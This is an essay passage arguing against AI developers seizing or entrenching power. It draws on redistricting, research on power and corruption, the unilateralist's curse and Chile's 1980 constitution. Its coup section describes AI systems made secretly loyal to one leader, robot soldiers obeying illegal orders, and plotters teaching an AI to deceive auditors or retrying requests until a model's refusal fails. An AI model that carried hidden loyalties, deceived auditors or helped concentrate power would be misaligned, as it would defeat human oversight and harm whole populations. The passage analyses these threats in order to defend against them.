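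The original condition makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the nuclear or company cases. California's Democrats said what they would do and why before Texas acted, and it is hard to believe that they would have set aside the commission's map that year if Texas had not acted. The published threat did not deter Texas. Perhaps the Republicans doubted that Californians would vote to carry it out, or expected to gain more in other states than they lost in California.

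Missouri and North Carolina soon drew new maps, each meant to win Republicans one more seat. In January 2026 Virginia's Democratic legislature voted for a constitutional amendment that would let it redraw its districts, and in February the Supreme Court declined to block California's map, having already let Texas use its new one. But Indiana's Republican-controlled senate had rejected a new map in December 2025 despite heavy pressure from the president, so it was wrong to argue there that every legislature would redraw its districts anyway.

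The comparison with AI is imperfect. All these maps will lapse after the next census, courts can review them, and a party that loses seats to one can still win them back. These limits make retaliation less dangerous, and also more tempting, than it would be in a contest to fix terms permanently. Governments may therefore respond to a first mover in AI more slowly than other states joined in the redistricting.

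## Whether the argument excuses power grabs

Even if a first mover's plans alarmed nobody, it would still be taking control that others had not granted and could not take back. Anyone who trusts themselves more than their opponents can make the argument for acting first. Our developer's directors would say they had no choice because their rivals would otherwise lock in something worse, and a military junta or the rivals themselves would say the same.

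The argument can still be valid, just as some people who plead self-defense are telling the truth even though murderers plead it too. But hearing someone make the argument hardly helps us tell a protector from a usurper. Suppose a third of the people who offer to take control in the name of some protection would abuse that control. If honest and dishonest people make the argument equally often, the chance that a given speaker would abuse control is still a third after we hear it. A court can check a plea of self-defense against wounds and witnesses, but no court would be strong enough to hear the case after a successful lock-in.

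### Distrusting one's own reasons

Would-be first movers can't settle whether they are justified by examining their own motives. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that people evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they were better than their corrupt rulers, and then to abuse power themselves. He suggests that they don't plan this, but that ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. He compares the human brain to "corrupted hardware" and argues that when seizing power seems righteous, that may be poor evidence that it would do any good.

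The fact that seizing power seems beneficial could be poor evidence that it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people consider seizing power on 1,000 occasions, and that doing so would benefit everyone on 50 of them. It seems beneficial on 45 of those 50 occasions, but also on 570 of the other 950. Someone who thinks seizing power would be beneficial then has a 45 in 615 chance of being right, or about 7 per cent.

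Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule against cheating to seize power, even when doing so would benefit the group. He says "would" because if the rule only covered power grabs that *seem* beneficial, people could reply that theirs really is. He still thinks consequences are what matter, but he thinks people with unreliable judgment get better consequences by following the rule.

This kind of bias can distort the break-even condition because a first mover has to estimate the value of its own settlement. In the earlier example, a settlement worth 60 justified acting if the chance of a rival's lock-in exceeded 52 per cent. If the directors have overrated their settlement and it is really worth 40, the threshold is 68 per cent.

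Bias can also favor doing nothing, as when an official would lose a comfortable job by objecting. Yudkowsky accepts that minds that overestimated the harm of acting in their own interest would need the opposite rule. His argument therefore gives people a reason to distrust plans that increase their own power, not a reason for caution in general.

Yudkowsky exempts well-designed AI because he thinks corruption by power is a biological adaptation that would not appear in software by itself. This is less reassuring for models trained on human writing, which is full of self-serving arguments. The exemption also doesn't cover a developer who uses an AI to take power, since the developer's motives are human. Yudkowsky's rule is also hard to reconcile with his later interest in pivotal acts, because a group that carried one out would probably end up with something close to a government's power.

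Good motives wouldn't satisfy the people who had to live under the result. Schliesser, who accuses MacAskill's movement of legislating for humanity without authority or consent, grants that MacAskill's intentions are good. Drawing on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, he argues that forcing people to take part in ends they find repugnant is a very serious harm that predictably leads to indignation and resistance. Resistance also lowers a first mover's chance of success. One commenter on his post finds it "revealingly narcissistic" to think that one's own generation has an influence later ones will lack. The first people with a new technology might really have such influence, but the belief deserves extra scrutiny because it flatters those who hold it.

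### When several people of goodwill can each act

Too many people can act even when none of them is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which everyone cares only about the common good and any one member can act for everybody. One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have imported them for hunting, but only one had to. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, thinking that a few could do little harm.

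Suppose an action would be harmful, and each of N actors has a chance e of wrongly judging it good. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − e)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − e)^N.

If each actor independently has a 10 per cent chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent for five actors and 65 per cent for ten. The risk rises with the number of actors, even though each one's judgment is no worse.

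The formula assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same intelligence report, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 10 per cent. AI developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so the true figure for them is probably between 10 per cent and the formula's result. However, when every actor makes the same mistake, nobody is left to object to it.

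Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each actor should estimate the action's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it a bad idea. In one of their models, a lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two actors, the estimate should exceed about half of a typical error, and with four, it should exceed a full typical error. A majority vote would also help, but they point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who chose not to develop the ability because they thought it dangerous. A poll of the leading AI companies would have this fault, and would also leave out nearly everyone who had to live with the decision.

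They admit that history may not support them, since lone dissenters started much of what people now call progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who had feared the missile gap and later leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear warning to be false. The essay argues that society already punishes dissent heavily and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further.

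These cases show that acting alone can be right, but none of these people took control of others. Tubman freed people from their owners' power, and Ellsberg gave the public information it could use against its government. Their actions are much better precedents for an employee who exposes a secret plan to take over than for the directors who made the plan.

### What power does to people

Power might make people worse, attract people who are already bad, or let people do what they always wanted to. If it changes people, a first mover's sincerity now is a weak guarantee of how they will act later. Choosing carefully who gets power could help more if the main problem is that it attracts the wrong people.

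Samuel Bendahan and colleagues found signs that power changes leaders in experiments with real money, where leaders could pay themselves more by reducing the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers and more discretion did this more often. In a second experiment, with 240 people, honest leaders behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. This result is some evidence against Soares's hope that a team decent enough to solve alignment would also give up control of the world.

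The economists Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig compared winners and runners-up in Indian state elections. The winners' wealth grew three to five percentage points faster per year. Ambition alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the runners-up had wanted office too, but office may have given the winners more opportunities.

Dominant people who seek power may also be less honest before they have any. *Cheating at the Top*, published in 2021, found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than holding power did. In one experiment in India, students who appeared to cheat when reporting dice rolls were more likely to want government work, but in a similar experiment in Denmark, honest students were more likely to want it.

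Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found evidence that power strengthens the effect of people's existing moral differences. Participants could each take up to ten points from a shared pool, which might run out. After writing about an ordinary day, they took about 6.5 points each, regardless of how central being moral was to how they saw themselves. After writing about a time when they had power, those for whom it was less central took about 7.5, and those for whom it was more central took about 5.5.

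Other results are weaker or mixed. *When those who know do share*, from 2019, reports little evidence that power makes people keep useful information from their group. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a 2023 review, describes worse effects of power, but some of its evidence is poor. It cites a finding that standing in a "high-power" pose raises testosterone and tolerance for risk. A later experiment with 200 people found neither effect, and the original study's lead author has said she no longer believes in them.

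In all these experiments, someone other than the participants set the rules and could stop the game, and the stakes were small. The results don't show what a person would do with power that nobody could check, so they neither confirm nor refute Herd's view that secure power improves people. But they give some support to dividing power. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior* found that participants were more honest when power was more evenly balanced, and that people who had already held power were more inclined to lie to keep it.

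### How AI could make a coup easier

In the past, nobody could seize a country without help. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains military coups with a theory from the political scientist Naunihal Singh, in which most soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid shooting each other. The plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that the army has already joined them. If nobody contradicts them, a small fraction of the army can be enough to take power. But the new rulers still need other people to run the country, and Davidson cites an unpopular military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power.

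Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI more capable than human experts could remove these obstacles in three ways:

- *Loyalty to one leader.* A government might buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. If the head of state gave an illegal order, some of the robots might follow it.
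- *Secret loyalty.* A chief executive could have a company's AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on until it reached systems used by the army.
- *Exclusive access.* A few executives or officials could keep the best AI for weapons design, hacking and political strategy to themselves.

Davidson thinks a plotter might succeed if just a tenth of a country's military systems were secretly loyal to them, as long as the rest did nothing in a crisis. So even a well-tested army could be vulnerable.

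Our developer would need some of the same advantages to enforce a ban on one-person rule, and one director could then use them to rule alone.

Forethought's safeguards are meant to stop anyone from getting that far. MacAskill adopted some of them for his own list, such as law-abiding AI and the use of several military suppliers. Developers would also train AI systems to refuse to plant hidden loyalties, and outside auditors would examine the models and their training data. No single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Forethought also advises against a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

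A determined leader could remove many of these measures. Forethought replies that some of them, such as the terms of a contract, can't be changed unless another party agrees. Many leaders might also be opportunists who would seize power only if an easy chance came up. As with Moorhouse's deals, even powerful people have a reason to agree to safeguards while nobody knows who will get the chance to seize power.

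The subject seemed less remote in 2026, when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally because it could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic limited access to its staff, some customers and partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, who could use it to repair their systems. Forethought had recommended giving such abilities to defenders first. Some people worried afterwards that plotters with a similar model would need fewer accomplices to disrupt a government at a critical moment. There was also concern that a private company had decided which institutions could defend themselves, without any public rules. Anthropic may have chosen well, but a less careful company could have used the same discretion to favor its friends.

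### Staging a coup to prevent one

In *AI-enabled coups*, a forum discussion of Forethought's report, a commenter imagined leaders who guarded against a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Another replied that this was "just doing a coup before someone else does". A third pointed out that only one small group can win such a contest, that it probably won't be yours, and that your allies may turn on you. This commenter thought it better to work with everyone else to make coups impossible.

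Another participant made a more serious case that a coup might be the best thing that could happen, if rule by a human usurper would prevent an AI takeover and be only a tenth as bad. If a fully good future is worth 1 and an AI takeover 0, a coup that reliably prevented an AI takeover would be worth 0.9. It would then be better than waiting if the risk of an AI takeover were above 10 per cent.

Finnveden replied that a coup could make an AI takeover easier. Plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to supervise those systems, because most people would oppose the plot. Suppose an AI takeover is worth nothing and a human usurper would destroy a tenth of the future's value. If x is the chance that the AI keeps the power, attempting the coup is worth 0.9(1 − x). If the risk of an AI takeover without a coup is 30 per cent, waiting is worth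 0.7, so the coup is better only if x is below about 22 per cent. If the usurper would destroy half the future's value, the coup is worse than waiting even if the AI obeys perfectly.

He also thought that a successful coup would show that alignment had gone fairly well, since the AI had handed the power back. But in that case an AI takeover would have been unlikely anyway, so successful coups would mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

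According to a further reply, someone plotting a coup would probably do things like teach an AI to deceive auditors or carry out the AI's plans without fully understanding them. Audits and strong security would make both coups and AI takeovers less likely, so people who fear misaligned AI can usually work against coups as well. The reply included a possible exception, a single central project, which could make misalignment less likely but a coup more likely.

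### Chile's 1980 constitution

Chile's military government tried to bind its opponents before they could return to power. The army overthrew Salvador Allende, an elected Marxist president, in September 1973, and the regime went on to kill more than 3,000 people. Jaime Guzmán, a law professor who advised the regime's leader, Augusto Pinochet, helped design a new constitution. In 1979 he explained that if the regime's adversaries came to govern, the constitution should constrain them to act much as its authors would wish. He compared this to marking out a playing field so narrow that the players could hardly do otherwise.

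Officially, 67 per cent of voters approved the constitution in September 1980, but there was no electoral register and the opposition could not campaign freely. Pinochet lost a referendum on his continued rule in 1988, and an elected government took office in March 1990. The regime had already placed several limits on that government, in the constitution and in later laws.

| Device | What it did | When it ended | Years under elected governments |
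|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Marxist and similar movements | Outlawed many of the regime's opponents | 1989 | 0 |
| Pinochet's command of the army | Kept him in charge of it after he left the presidency | 1998 | 8 |
| Secure military commanders | Stopped presidents from freely dismissing them | 2005 | 15 |
| Appointed senators | Gave seats to people whom voters had not chosen | 2006 | 16 |
| Two-seat electoral districts | Gave the second-placed list one seat unless the first had twice its votes | 2015 | 25 |
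| Supermajorities for important laws | Required four sevenths of legislators to change them | 2023 | Nearly 33 |

The devices worked well together. In 1990 the governing coalition held 22 of the 38 elected seats in the Senate, but nine appointed senators left it in the minority. Guzmán gained personally from the electoral rule. In 1989 he won a Senate seat with about 17 per cent of his district's vote, while Ricardo Lagos lost with about 31 per cent. Lagos's list came first but did not get twice the votes of Guzmán's, so each list received one seat, and the seat for Lagos's list went to his running mate.

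None of these devices proved permanent. The right had less reason to defend appointed senators once center-left presidents could help fill the seats, and it agreed to abolish them in 2005. People who design a rule to favor their own side can't be sure who will benefit from it later. But the devices lasted long enough to shape policy on pensions, schools and labor for a generation.

Replacing the whole document has proved harder than amending it. After mass protests in 2019, 78 per cent of voters asked for a new constitution. In September 2022, 62 per cent rejected a draft from a convention in which the left was strong. In December 2023, 56 per cent rejected one from a council that the right dominated, so the much-amended 1980 text remains in force. Chile's experience shows that a constitution can outlast its enforcers when its opponents can't agree on a replacement, but voters did not endorse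 the original by rejecting two alternatives.

Guzmán probably believed he was protecting Chile from something worse, and his reasoning fits every step of the argument for acting first. His sincerity did not reduce the harm to the regime's victims.

### The victims of restraint

Defenders can answer that someone who could stop a dictator, but declines for fear of becoming one, leaves other people to suffer the dictatorship. In the earlier example of 1,000 occasions, Yudkowsky's rule prevents 570 harmful seizures of power but also forbids 45 good ones. The rule therefore makes things worse overall if a good seizure does at least 13 times as much good as a bad one does harm.

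People who think the alternative is extinction may believe the ratio is that high. But a mistaken first mover could use the same technology to entrench a terrible regime for just as long, and counting that harm as well as the benefits brings the ratio back down.

The defenders' better reply is that some people have entrenched protections without grabbing power. A participant in the forum discussion mentioned "defensive democracy", the European practice of restricting groups that would use democratic freedoms to end democracy. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids amendments that would end democratic government or the protection of human dignity, and the country's constitutional court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. The drafters had seen Hitler use an elected parliament to destroy the republic, so they too entrenched protections for fear of what others might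 entrench later.

The Basic Law differed from Chile's constitution in how it was made and whom it favored. Delegates from elected state parliaments drafted it and most of those parliaments approved it, although Germany was under Allied occupation. It reserved no seats for its drafters and left the German people free to replace it. The party bans remain controversial, and a worse court could have abused them. Still, the Basic Law is a precedent for protecting democracy without ruling the people being protected.

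### Checks on the first mover

We can also apply the earlier tests for an entrenched rule to its author. Our developer's directors could seek the consent of outsiders who were free to refuse, accept the same limits as everyone else, and let somebody else enforce those limits. A usurper can talk about rights as well as a protector can, but would have to give up more to meet these conditions.

Suppose again that a third of would-be first movers are usurpers. If 80 per cent of protectors and only 20 per cent of usurpers would accept an outside veto, the chance that someone is a usurper falls to about 11 per cent if he accepts and rises to about 67 per cent if he refuses. Unlike the argument itself, his response to a veto gives us some evidence of whether he is a usurper. A usurper might still accept a veto and ignore it once he was strong enough, so the outsiders need a way to enforce it before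 he has a decisive advantage.

There should not be too many separate vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues note that their formula also applies when any member of a group can block a good initiative, as with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If ten bodies must all approve a good protection and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the protection fails 65 per cent of the time. If eight approvals are enough, it fails only about 7 per cent of the time. These figures again assume independent mistakes, and ten bodies chosen by the developer would hardly be independent.

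A first mover in an emergency may say there is no time to ask others. That is sometimes true, but it supports only the smallest measure that would deal with the emergency, and it becomes less convincing the longer the measure lasts. It is also no reason to exempt the first mover from its own rules.

### AI systems that refuse

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on protesters. This applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the people seeking power use a fair process, remain accountable and act openly. If Claude is persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it. Yudkowsky gave people very similar advice, but he exempted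 AIs from it.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, gives Anthropic credit for this but points out that the document does not cover some specialized models, including those for the American military. This gap matters because people attempting a coup would need obedient machines most in the military. He also objects that a company wrote the rules without public authority and could drop them if they became inconvenient.

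Contracts did more than the constitution when the government put pressure on Anthropic. Abiri recounts that in February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labeled the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. The military still used Claude during the American strikes on Iran in March, because it had built Claude too deeply into its systems to remove it quickly. Forethought is right that a government can't rewrite a contract alone, but the government can punish the other party for insisting on the terms.

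OpenAI puts more weight on human control. Its *Model Spec* (2025) says the company will not allow people to use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version leaves these red lines unchanged. That version also tells the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, to report signs that someone has compromised the oversight, and not to substitute its own judgment about what future society should choose.

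A model that second-guesses society less is less likely to take over on its own initiative, but it may also be less likely to resist a developer who has gone bad. Mowshowitz notes that only the Model Spec can give the model instructions of the highest rank. An executive therefore shouldn't be able to cancel a red line by typing an order, but OpenAI can still revise the document. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But if one company's model will help with a coup, its competitors' refusals may not be enough to prevent it.

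Refusal is also unreliable if a plotter can keep asking. Suppose a model wrongly helps with 5 per cent of requests for a crucial step in a coup. By the same formula as before, a plotter who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of getting help. Now suppose each refusal also has a 20 per cent chance of alerting an auditor who can stop him. The auditor then provides most of the protection, because the plotter's chance of getting help before he is caught falls to about 21 per cent, however many times he is willing to try.

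A developer could avoid the refusals by training a copy of the model without the rules. Forethought therefore recommends that companies avoid making such copies, or require several people's permission to use them. It also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each model after training and storing it in several safe places, so that any later change to the model could be detected. This would restrain the directors only if someone outside the company kept a copy of the fingerprint and had the right to check it against the model in use.
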